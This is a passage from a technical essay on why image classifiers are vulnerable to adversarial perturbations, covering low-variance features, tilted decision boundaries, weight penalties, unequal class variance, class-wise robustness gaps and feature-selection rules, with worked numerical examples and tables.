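Suppose a classifier uses feature A, which contributes 4 to the average margin, and 500 uninformative features, each with a spread of 0.01. With 10,000 training examples, the estimated half-gap of each uninformative feature is about 0.0001 and its weight is about 1. On clean data, each adds noise of about 0.01 to the score. Because the features are independent, most of this noise cancels, and the total from all 500 has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √500 = 0.22, compared with 2 from A.

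A dense attacker picks the direction of every change, so nothing cancels. The average size of the weights is about 0.8, and a budget of 0.1 moves the score by 0.1 × 500 × 0.8 = 40, ten times the margin that A provides. The effect depends heavily on the spread:

| Spread of the 500 features | Typical weight | Change in score under attack | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 8% |
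| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 40 | almost 100% |

With A alone, the attacked error is 3.6% and the clean error is 2.28%, compared with a clean error of 2.34% in every row. The difference in clean error is about seven mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, while chance alone makes the count vary by about 15, so an ordinary test would not reveal the fault. A test with random noise would be more likely to reveal it. Moving every feature up or down by 0.1 at random raises the error to about 9% for the last row, but only to 2.5% with A alone.

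More training data helps slowly, because the weights on uninformative features shrink only with the square root of the number of examples. Cutting the attack's effect from 40 to 4 would take a million examples.

Izmailov and colleagues describe the same mechanism without estimating its size. They say that nearly constant pixels with non-zero weights add an almost constant amount to every score, which the classifier's offset cancels. If the pixels together add 0.02 to each score, for instance, lowering the offset by 0.02 compensates. This fails when an attacker moves the pixels away from their usual values. When Izmailov and colleagues averaged the changes their attacks made to each pixel, they found large ones near the edges of the image, where few pixels help to distinguish a three from an eight. The attacks used these pixels but did not depend on them, since removing the low-variability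 pixels hardly reduced the error under attack.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016) had already described this weakness geometrically in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier's boundary, where the score is zero, is a flat surface perpendicular to its weight vector. They compare linear classifiers with a reference classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. The reference classifier's weight vector points from one class average to the other, and its boundary lies halfway between them. They measure another linear classifier's vulnerability by the angle between its weight vector and the reference classifier's. When this angle is large, the boundary passes close to the data.

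Rotating the boundary usually changes many predictions. It changes very few if the weight vector turns towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin derive the share of inputs that change class when the weight vector's angle towards that direction goes from θ₁ to θ₂:

(arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)) / π

Here r is the spread along the low-variance direction divided by the spread along the direction the weight vector turns away from. If r is 0.001, turning the vector from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions, but it reduces the distance from each class average to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was. In the same way, the weights on the 500 uninformative features above turn the weight vector 80 degrees away from feature A and cut the average distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.18.

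In the extreme case, the data don't vary at all in some direction. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, construct an example in which every input lies on a single line, with one class on each side of the origin. A linear classifier whose weight vector is almost at right angles to the line still classifies every input correctly, so no other classifier can do better on clean data. Yet a step off the line can flip any prediction, and the example can be constructed to make that step arbitrarily short.

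Tanay and Griffin also tested whether training produces such tilts. They used support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers trained to leave a wide gap between two classes, with an adjustable penalty on large weights. In an artificial task, each image had a left half of random pixels and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new data. With a suitable penalty, the SVM's weight vector stayed within 3 degrees of the line between the class averages. Without one, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and its weight vector turned by 87 degrees. Barely visible perturbations could then change its predictions.

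The same pattern appeared with handwritten threes and sevens. The angle was 4 degrees under the strongest of seven penalties and 83 degrees under the weakest. An intermediate penalty gave the lowest error on test images. With penalties weaker than that, training error approached zero, test error rose, and more of the weight went to combinations of pixels that vary little. The estimation-noise argument predicts this, because the added weight reflects accidents of the training sample.

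Some tilts don't come from overfitting. Feature B also turns the weight vector, but it improves accuracy on new data. Tanay and Griffin's classification separates such useful tilts from those that bring no benefit. They suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks come from useless tilts, because the perturbations look like faint random noise in both deep networks and classifiers with useless tilts. That resemblance is weak evidence, since networks also rely on useful non-robust features.

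### Does the number of features matter?

Tanay and Griffin also dispute the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many small changes add up. They object that the score also grows with the number of features, so the attack's effect relative to the score stays the same. To test this, they enlarged the threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise and trained an SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error of 2.7%. Each misclassified 99% of the test images once the perturbations reached about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images have 51 times as many pixels.

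Their second objection comes from their artificial task. Before they added the corrupted images, the SVM separated the classes perfectly and gave almost no weight to the random left half. To bring an image to the boundary, they had to turn its entire right half grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes. So the classifier had no adversarial examples, even though it was linear and had 10,000 features. Their last objection is that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the difference between an average three and an average seven, unlike the faint noise that fools deep networks.

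These results limit the linear explanation but don't contradict its arithmetic. Enlarging an image adds pixels that are about as informative as the old ones, so the tipping point (the weighted average half-gap) hardly changes. But adding the 500 uninformative features lowers the tipping point from 1 to 0.01. Extra features make a classifier more vulnerable if they are weaker than the existing ones and still receive substantial weight. The random pixels in the artificial task received little weight because their spread was large (0.29).

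### Penalties on large weights

A common way to prevent overfitting is to add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the error that training minimises. For a linear classifier that minimises squared error on independent features, the weights are then proportional to

m/(s² + λ)

The penalty for a given weight is the same on every feature, but a weight on a low-variance feature does less to reduce the training error, so the penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance features most. With λ = 0.005, the weight on feature A falls only from 4 to 3.9, while the weights on the 500 uninformative features, which have a variance of 0.0001, fall by a factor of 51. The dense attack then moves the score by only 0.8 through these features, instead of 40, and the attacked error drops from almost 100% to 8%, with no loss of clean accuracy. This works without anyone choosing which features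 to delete. Adversarial training has a similar effect on the weights.

Standardisation removes this protection because, once every feature has a variance of 1, adding λ no longer shrinks the weights of features that originally varied little more than it shrinks the other weights. The weights of these features now shrink by about 0.5%, and they are still close to 1 when we convert them back into units of brightness.

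Tanay and Griffin observed this on the threes and sevens when they standardised each pixel and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. The test error was only 1.2%, but the weight vector lay 86 degrees from the line between the class averages, further than with any penalty on the original pixels. A few pixels near the edge of the image had by far the largest weights, and an attacker could change the prediction without altering the digit.

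Whitening had an even stronger effect. It rescales the data to a variance of 1 along each principal component (the directions in which the images vary most, next most and so on). Some components had no real variance, but rounding errors gave them a tiny amount, which the rescaling magnified. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, yet perturbations with a length of around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its predictions. Random changes could also do this. Leaving components unscaled when their variance is below a set minimum avoids the problem.

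Izmailov and colleagues standardised their pixels, so any weight penalty in their SVMs would have done little to keep weight off the nearly constant pixels at the edges. This may be one reason their attacks changed those pixels so much. They did not test alternatives to deletion such as leaving the pixels in their original units or penalising each weight according to its pixel's original spread.

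### Directions in which the training data never vary

The formula 1/(s√n) is undefined when the spread is exactly zero, and the weight then depends on the training method. An SVM builds its weight vector from differences between training examples, so it gives no weight to a direction in which the examples are all alike. On the threes and sevens, about 145 of the 783 directions that Tanay and Griffin examined had no variation, and none of the SVMs they trained on the original pixels had a boundary tilted along those directions.

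A neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them in many small steps. In the first layer, each step adds multiples of the training inputs to a neuron's weights. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, these steps add nothing to the weights on that pixel, so they keep their random starting values. The network's score therefore changes if an attacker brightens the pixel.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this argument from single pixels to any direction in which the data don't vary. Their networks have one layer of m neurons, each of which outputs zero when its weighted input is negative, and training changes only that layer's weights. The inputs have d features, but they vary in only d − ℓ directions, which leaves ℓ empty ones. With standard starting weights, the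 score's gradient along the empty directions is very likely to be at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

where k is the number of neurons active for the given input. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are empty, this is 0.35. With 784 features of typical size 1, an input has a length of 28, and training practically stops once the scores are moderately large. A perturbation much shorter than the input may then be enough to flip the prediction.

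A large gradient doesn't guarantee a flip, because the gradient may change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that a perturbation along the empty directions can flip the prediction and that the same direction works for every input. This theorem requires far more empty directions than neurons. With 784 features, it doesn't apply to networks with more than three neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their method of proof, and their experiments show similar effects in larger networks.

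Real images only approximately meet the assumption of empty directions. In MNIST, 86 principal components hold 90% of the variance and 153 hold 95%, but the remaining directions still vary a little. For a linear model that minimises squared error, the number of steps needed to learn a weight is roughly 1 divided by the product of the step size and the feature's variance. With a step size of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, that is about 100,000 steps. In a shorter run, the weight stays near its starting value and chance differences in the sample have little effect on it. Standardising the features also removes this delay.

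One remedy is to start with smaller weights, which reduces the gradient along the empty directions in proportion. Another is a weight penalty, which shrinks the untrained weights by the same fraction at every step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on MNIST images reduced to 32 principal components. Attacks then needed larger perturbations, whether they were confined to the empty directions or unrestricted. Attacks within the 32 components worked almost as well as before, so smaller starting weights do little to reduce vulnerability that comes from features the network has learned.

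### Evidence that networks ignore uninformative features

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They measured how far an input must move in various directions before a network changes its prediction, and found that networks are largely insensitive to directions that don't help separate the classes.

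In one experiment, a network with ten hidden layers was trained on 10,000 artificial examples with 100 features. A single direction separated the classes, and the other 99 contained random noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the perturbation could use only the other 99. This result is compatible with the estimation-noise argument, because the noise had a spread of 1, at which the formula gives each uninformative feature a weight of only about 0.01. The experiment shows that networks can ignore uninformative features that vary a lot, but it did not test uninformative features that hardly vary.

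Their test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, conflicts more directly with the work of Melamed and colleagues. An image can be split into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from every training image, so the data had no variance in those directions. The trained network became insensitive to small high-frequency perturbations, which should have remained effective if its weights in those directions had kept their random starting values. The same happened when they briefly continued training a network on the filtered images after it had been trained on the full ones.

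The results probably differ because the networks are of different kinds. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. A filter's few weights determine its response to both coarse and fine patterns, so training on coarse patterns also changes how it responds to fine ones. In the networks that Melamed and colleagues analyse, every neuron has a separate weight for every pixel, and training can change the response to the data without changing the response along the empty directions. They leave convolutional networks to future work. The theorem and the experiment can therefore both be right, but the theorem's prediction does not hold for image networks in general.

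Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the network trained on the original CIFAR-10 images was sensitive across the whole range of frequencies. Filtering the training images removed the sensitivity to fine patterns, so they concluded that those patterns had carried information about the class. Much of a convolutional network's sensitivity to faint patterns may therefore come from useful features like B. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, adds that adversarial training exploits networks' tendency to ignore uninformative features, and that the resulting insensitivity helps when training data are scarce. The estimation-noise formula gives uninformative features the largest weights in that same case.

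### Recent work on perturbations off the data manifold

Researchers often describe realistic inputs as lying on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. Melamed and colleagues consider a flat manifold, and their empty directions point away from it. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists departures from the manifold as one explanation of adversarial examples, along with non-robust features, local linearity and the shape of the decision boundary.

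Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the shape of the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all the earlier ones. In a network with ordinary training, about the first fifty perturbations were too small to notice. In a linear classifier with ten classes, this search can find at most nine perturbations for any image, so a single tilted flat boundary cannot explain the result.

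Paiton and colleagues chose the directions by their distance to the boundary, and the boundary can be close because of low-variance directions or because of features that vary a lot. They also compared two convolutional architectures and found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter.

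## When one class varies much less than the other

The two-class model gives each feature the same spread in both classes, so a single feature's best boundary lies halfway between the class averages. But many real features vary far more in one class than in the other. For example, a pixel on the left side of the image is blank in nearly every image of a 3, but the ink there varies a lot among images of an 8. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) models an extreme case, in which each of three classes has a feature that follows a bell curve in that class and is exactly zero in the other two.

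Izmailov and colleagues list low variability in a single class as a separate cause of vulnerability. They argue that it affects even features with a wide gap between the classes. They proposed it to explain why, on the pixels left after their strictest selection, attacks fooled the classifiers far more often on threes than on eights.

### A boundary close to the narrow class

Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.2 in the narrow class, and an average of 2 and a spread of 1 in the wide class. The classes are equally common, and the attacker can move the feature by ε = 0.5. Half the gap between the averages is 1, which is twice ε, so in the two-class model the feature would be worth keeping.

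The rule with the lowest clean error assigns each value to the class whose bell curve is higher there. The two curves have the same height where

x²/(2 × 0.2²) − (x − 2)²/2 = ln 5

The solutions are about −0.64 and 0.47. Values between them count as narrow and all others as wide. The wide class lies on the upper side, but its bell curve falls so slowly that it is also the higher of the two below −0.64.

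On clean data this rule misclassifies 1% of the narrow class and 6% of the wide class. The upper boundary is 2.4 narrow spreads from 0, so natural variation rarely crosses it. But that distance is only 0.47, and the attacker can move the feature by 0.5. This is enough to push any narrow value above −0.03 over the upper boundary and any value below −0.14 over the lower one. Only the values in between are safe, so the narrow class's error rises to 80% under attack. For the wide class the same shift is only half a spread, and its error rises to 15%. The average error goes from 3.5% to 48%.

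A single threshold at 1 works much better under attack, lowering the average error to 16%, but it raises the average clean error to 8%. Deleting the feature would leave only guessing, with a 50% error on both clean and attacked inputs. The feature is therefore useful even against this attacker, and the vulnerability comes from where the rule puts the boundary.

Much of the damage comes from the lower boundary. Removing it reduces the narrow class's error under attack from 80% to 56% and raises the average clean error by less than 0.2 percentage points.

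Varying the spread of the narrow class separates the effect of the variance from the effect of the boundary:

| Spread of the narrow class | Upper boundary of the best clean rule | Average clean error | Average attacked error | Average attacked error with a threshold at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 8.5% | 25% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 3.5% | 48% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 55% | 15% |

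If the threshold is fixed, narrowing one class only makes the classifier more robust. But the rule that is most accurate on clean data puts its boundary closer to that class as it narrows, and at a spread of 0.1 an attacker can flip every member of the class.

Izmailov and colleagues instead compare a class's distribution before and after the attack. They point out that a small shift moves a narrow class out of its own dense region into a sparse one. In the example, the narrow bell curve overlaps with its shifted copy by only 21%, and the wide one by 80%. But these overlaps don't depend on the classifier's decision rule, so they don't determine how many points the attack flips. With a threshold at 1, it flips only 0.6% of the narrow class. A shift that is large relative to the spread is harmful only if the decision boundary is close by. The third premise of the 2018 claim, that small variance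 in one class is enough to cause harm, therefore holds for classifiers that minimise clean error but not for classifiers in general.

Image classifiers similarly lose clean accuracy when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with the most accurate model trained without regard to attacks. The robust models' clean accuracy was 12 percentage points lower on average, and that of the ten most robust was still about 6 points lower.

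### When even the optimal classifier is fragile

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) proved that the same thing can happen with any number of features for the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest clean error.

In the simplest symmetric case, two classes have the same spread in every direction. If this spread is small compared with the distance between the class means, almost every input keeps its predicted class under any perturbation shorter than half that distance.

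A second symmetric case is closer to images. Each class is made up of flat pieces, and each piece is a bell curve that varies a lot in a few directions and only slightly, with spread σ, in the rest. The data are symmetric if σ and the amounts of variation along the pieces are the same throughout both classes. As σ approaches zero, the optimal classifier picks the class with the nearest piece. A perturbation can't change an input's distance to any piece by more than the perturbation's length, so for almost every input, perturbations shorter than half the smallest distance between the two classes' pieces don't change the predicted class.

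Richardson and Weiss let one class's variance shrink to zero in the direction where it varies least, while the other class keeps some variance in every direction. Almost every input from the first class then lies arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary, however far apart the means are. In the example above, a narrow spread of 0.01 would put the upper boundary at 0.036. The theorem also covers classes made up of several bell curves, provided that each curve in one class has a counterpart in the other that is wide in the direction where the first is narrow.

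None of these results depends on the number of features. An optimal classifier can be fragile with only two features, and Richardson and Weiss show an optimal classifier that is robust with 49,152, where the task is to tell apart noisy copies of two face images. High dimension alone therefore can't explain adversarial examples.

The paper also proves a version of this result for features with a limited set of values. Suppose a feature almost always has the same value in one class, while the other class can produce any combination of values. Changing that feature by one step then flips the optimal prediction for almost every input from the first class. For example, if harmless apps almost never request a certain permission, adding it could make a harmless app look malicious. Malware authors want malicious apps to look harmless, so they would need a feature that hardly varies among malicious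 apps.

To test the theory on images, Richardson and Weiss needed data with a known optimal classifier, so they fitted a mixture model to each class of a real dataset and drew new images from the models. This gave them 12 face tasks, such as telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and three tasks of telling two digits apart. In the symmetric version, every component had the same noise, with a spread of 0.01. For the asymmetric version, they added one broad component to each class, with a spread of 0.5 in every direction. Each class's narrow components were then much narrower than the other class's broad component, though neither class was narrower overall.

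The optimal classifier was almost 100% accurate on every dataset. The average straight-line length of the perturbation needed to fool it was very different:

| Task | Asymmetric data | Symmetric data |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Smiling or not | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

For faces, perturbations with an average length below 1.5 were almost invisible, while those around 3 changed the picture noticeably.

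Richardson and Weiss then trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric data, where the optimal classifier is robust. Convolutional networks learned a fragile rule in all 15 tasks. For smiling faces, the average perturbation that flipped the decision was 0.86 for the network and 3.14 for the optimal classifier. Adding layers, filters or training images (up to a million) made no significant difference. A linear SVM was even more fragile, at 0.58. An SVM with a radial kernel, which compares inputs with training examples by distance and can draw curved boundaries, reached 2.23. The three types of classifier had the same order of robustness on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, although the radial SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the network on CIFAR-10.

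Unequal variance is therefore enough to make a classifier fragile, but convolutional networks can be fragile without it. The experiments don't show how much unequal variance contributes to fragility in real photographs, because Richardson and Weiss added the broad components themselves. When tested on real photographs, networks trained on their symmetric faces were only about 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces, so the artificial faces capture most of what matters for accuracy on unperturbed images. They may still differ from real faces in the directions with the least variance, which are the ones the theorem is about.

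Even when the classifier with the fewest clean errors is fragile, a robust one with slightly more clean errors may exist. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) considers bell-curve classes, each with its own pattern of variation, and derives conditions under which each class is concentrated enough for a robust classifier to exist. Xiong and colleagues report that robustness is associated with dense, widely separated classes. The one-feature example has a dense, narrow class and well-separated means, and a robust threshold exists, but minimising clean error doesn't produce it.

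### Robust training and the wide class

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the narrow class and toward the wide one, so the classifier makes more errors on the wide class. Xu, Liu and colleagues proved this in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) for linear classifiers on data with d features. Each feature has half-gap η, with spread σ in the narrow class and Kσ in the wide class. The features are equally informative, so the classifier weights them equally and training only has to choose the offset.

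The linear classifier with the lowest clean error makes more mistakes on the wide class than on the narrow one. The linear classifier with the lowest error under attack makes even more clean mistakes on the wide class and fewer on the narrow one. When ε < η, a dense attack in effect reduces each half-gap from η to η − ε, as in the two-class model, so the best classifier under attack is the best clean classifier for classes with that smaller half-gap.

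The one-feature example corresponds to d = 1 and K = 5. The attack moves the class averages to 0.5 and 1.5. The best threshold for the shifted classes is 0.38 above the narrow class's average, slightly less than the 0.47 for the original classes. Since the attack moved that average from 0 to 0.5, the threshold is now at 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.88. It has moved 0.41 towards the wide class, almost as much as the 0.5 by which the attacker can move the feature.

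| Threshold | Clean error, narrow | Clean error, wide | Attacked error, narrow | Attacked error, wide | Average attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (fewest clean errors) | 0.9% | 6% | 56% | 15% | 35% |
| 0.67 (equal attacked errors) | 0.04% | 9% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.88 (fewest attacked errors) | under 0.01% | 13% | 3% | 27% | 15% |
| 1 (midpoint) | under 0.01% | 16% | 0.6% | 31% | 16% |

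Richardson and Weiss's theorem concerns the rule that makes the fewest errors on clean data, under which the narrow class is the vulnerable one. Xu and colleagues' result concerns moving the threshold from 0.47 to 0.88, which protects the narrow class and leaves the wide class with most of the errors. The results are consistent because they describe different boundaries on the same data.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses the term "adversarial Bayes classifier" for a rule with the lowest possible error under attack. In the example, such a rule would also have a lower boundary, but it would be at about −1.35 instead of −0.64 and would affect hardly any inputs.

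Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has equally many images of each class. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. Under ordinary training the attacked error was 100% for every class. Adversarial training helped some classes much more than others:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Attacked error, adversarial training |
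|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The classes that were already hardest lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness, as the model predicts for the wide class. But Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether cats vary more than cars, so the experiment doesn't test whether variance is the cause. It also can't show whether ordinary training leaves narrow classes more vulnerable, because at this budget the attack fools the ordinary network on every image.

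*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes the gaps to unequal distances between classes. Cats resemble dogs, birds and deer more than they resemble cars or trucks, and adversarially trained networks confuse similar classes most often. In the two-class model, cats would then have small half-gaps instead of a large spread. Both explanations could be true, and either would make cats a hard class. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists biased representations acquired in pretraining as another possible cause.

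### Class gaps in current robust models

The gaps persist in newer models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) rated 17 robust CIFAR-10 models class by class. Their score uses a model's confidence to calculate a lower bound on the size of the perturbation, measured as straight-line distance, needed to change its prediction. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four, while cars had the highest in ten. Because the models were trained in many different ways, Shah and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the data.

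Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher average scores tend to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This finding depends on measuring the gap as a difference rather than a ratio. The model with the highest average scores 0.65 for cars and 0.34 for cats, a ratio of about two. One of the weaker models scores 0.26 for trucks and 0.02 for dogs, a ratio of more than ten. The stronger model has the larger difference, but it protects its worst class far better. Any error in the models' confidence also affects the scores, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

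Classes with equal spreads can also differ in robustness. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) shows that in such a model, any nonzero offset gives the classes different errors on both clean and attacked inputs. Such an offset arises when one class is rarer, because a classifier then makes fewer mistakes overall by favouring the common class. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) proves that the rare class's errors grow with the imbalance, and that adversarial training makes this class less robust than ordinary training does.

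Adversarial training moves the boundary towards a rare class, although it moves it away from a narrow one. For feature A from the earlier example, with m = 1 and s = 0.5, making class +1 ten times as common as class −1 moves the best clean boundary from 0 to −0.29, towards the rare class. An attack with ε = 0.5 reduces the effective half-gap to 0.5, so the feature is weaker evidence and the class frequencies count for more. The best boundary under attack is therefore at −0.58, which raises the rare class's attacked error from 34% at the clean boundary to 56%.

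*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes training methods that try to even out the differences between classes by giving weak classes more weight or adjusting the training attack for each class. Xu and colleagues tried both on CIFAR-10. Extra weight alone reduced the highest clean error of any class from 33.8% to 22.5%, but did little to reduce the part of the error under attack that comes from inputs close to the boundary. Combining it with a larger attack budget for weak classes during training lowered the highest error under attack of any class from 82.7% to 69.5%. The average error under attack also fell from 56.4% to 52.7%, but the average clean error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

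Moving from the best clean threshold to 0.67 lowers the average attacked error from 35% to 20% and makes the two classes equally robust. This is a counterexample to the claim in *FERD* (2025) that improving overall robustness "inevitably" creates large differences between classes. Raising the threshold further to 0.88 would reduce the average by another 5 percentage points, but the wide class would then have nine times the attacked error of the narrow one.

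## Variance, mutual information and the attacker's budget as tests for removal

Deleting feature B lowered the two-feature classifier's error under attack from 80% to 3.6%. With hundreds of features, a designer needs a rule for finding the ones like B. The 2018 claim suggests deleting features with low variance, and Xiong and colleagues recommend automated measures such as mutual information. Neither variance nor mutual information takes account of the attacker's budget, ε. But in the two-class model, the best defence against a dense attack is to delete exactly the features whose half-gap m is no larger than ε.

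### Variance

A variance filter deletes every feature whose variance is below some threshold, without using the class labels. Suppose feature C has the same spread as B, 0.02, but a half-gap of 0.15. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can reverse B but not C. If the filter uses the variance within each class, it will delete both or neither.

The variance over the whole dataset, s² + m², contains some information about the gap. It is 0.0029 for B and 0.0229 for C, so a threshold of 0.01, which is ε², would delete only B. A filter with threshold ε² never deletes a feature that would have helped against the attack, because if s² + m² is below ε², then m must be below ε. This guarantee requires equally common classes. If one class makes up only 10% of the data, the half-gap adds 0.36m² to the variance instead of m², and the same filter can delete features with half-gaps of up to 1.67ε. A filter that keeps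 a fixed number of features has no such guarantee, because its threshold doesn't depend on ε.

Even a well-placed threshold misses some features that an attacker can exploit. Feature D has the same half-gap as B, 0.05, but a spread of 0.5, so its variance is 0.25 and the filter keeps it. One such feature does little harm, but thousands together can make a classifier vulnerable, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

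### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the class. For a feature X with a limited set of values and a class Y, it is

I(X; Y) = sum over all x and y of p(x, y) · log₂[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is the share of inputs that have value x and belong to class y. For a continuous feature, an integral over x replaces the sum. If the feature and the class are independent, every ratio is 1 and the mutual information is zero. With two equally common classes, the maximum is 1 bit, which means that the feature determines the class.

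For example, suppose that 80% of malicious apps and 20% of harmless ones request a certain permission, and that half of all apps are malicious. Two of the four combinations of permission and class then have a share of 0.4 each, and the other two have 0.1 each. If permission and class were independent, all four shares would be 0.25. The mutual information is

0.8 · log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 · log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28 bits

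In the two-class model, let L be the log-odds that a feature gives in favour of an input's true class. L follows a normal distribution with mean 2(m/s)² and standard deviation 2m/s, and the mutual information is

I = 1 − average of log₂(1 + e^(−L))

Mutual information depends on the half-gap m and the spread s only through the ratio m/s. This ratio is 2 for A and 2.5 for B, so A has 0.91 bits and B has 0.98. A variance filter would keep A, but keeping only the feature with the most mutual information would select B, and the classifier would then have a clean error of 0.6% and an attacked error of 99.4%.

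Rescaling a feature, or applying any other reversible transformation, leaves its mutual information unchanged. If B is multiplied by 20, its half-gap becomes 1 and its spread 0.4, and it still has 0.98 bits. But an attack limit of ε = 0.1 is now much smaller relative to the feature, so the error under attack is only 1.2%. No test based on mutual information alone can distinguish these two cases, because mutual information doesn't depend on the feature's scale and the effect of ε does.

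Mutual information is a better test when the vulnerable features are individually weak. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature has 0.71 bits of mutual information with the label and each of the 10,000 weak features has about 0.0006, although together the weak features have 0.99. A filter that scores features separately would keep the strong feature and delete the rest, which is the right choice for robustness in this model.

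### The best weights under a dense attack

To find the rule for a dense attack, we assume that the features are independent and that every half-gap is positive (if one is negative, we reverse the feature's sign). Negative weights would then only lower the average margin. With positive weights, the attack reduces the average margin to the sum of w(m − ε), while the margin's standard deviation remains the square root of the sum of w²s². The attacked error depends only on the ratio of this reduced average to the standard deviation, so the best weights maximise that ratio.

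If m is at most ε, any weight on the feature adds variation to the margin without raising its average, so the best weight is zero. For the remaining features, let u = ws. The ratio becomes

(sum of u · (m − ε)/s) / √(sum of u²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when each u is proportional to (m − ε)/s. Dividing by s gives the full rule:

w = 0 if m ≤ ε, and w = (m − ε)/s² if m > ε

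*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) describes this as soft-thresholding the class means, which drops features below the threshold and reduces the weight of the others.

No nonlinear classifier can do better than the linear rule on such data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this by considering an attacker who moves both classes towards each other. The attacker shifts each feature by ε, or by m if m is smaller. Features with m ≤ ε then have the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier can use them to tell the classes apart. The half-gap of every other feature shrinks to m − ε, and the best classifier for the shifted data has the weights given above. No classifier can have a lower error under attack than that classifier has on the shifted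 data, and the linear rule reaches this limit.

Deletion is therefore exactly right for B and D and wrong for A and C, which need smaller weights:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gap m | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Spread s | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Variance over both classes | 1.25 | 0.0029 | 0.0229 | 0.2525 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| Best weight on clean data | 4 | 125 | 375 | 0.2 |
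| Best weight under attack, ε = 0.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 125 | 0 |

Suppose a designer keeps two of the four features and then trains for clean accuracy:

| Rule | Features kept | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | A, B, C, D | under 0.01% | 2.4% |
| Highest variance | A, D | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Most mutual information | B, C | under 0.01% | 5.7% |
| Half-gap above ε | A, C | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

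With these four features, selecting by variance or mutual information leaves the classifier more vulnerable than keeping all four. Selecting by variance removes C, the most useful feature under attack, while selecting by mutual information removes A and keeps B. Even with the right two features, training for clean accuracy gives C too much weight. Using the best weights under attack halves the remaining error to 0.1%.

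Which features to delete also depends on the attacker's budget. At ε = 0.04, B and D should both stay, and at ε = 0.2, C should be deleted as well. A designer who deletes features before training has to commit to one budget.

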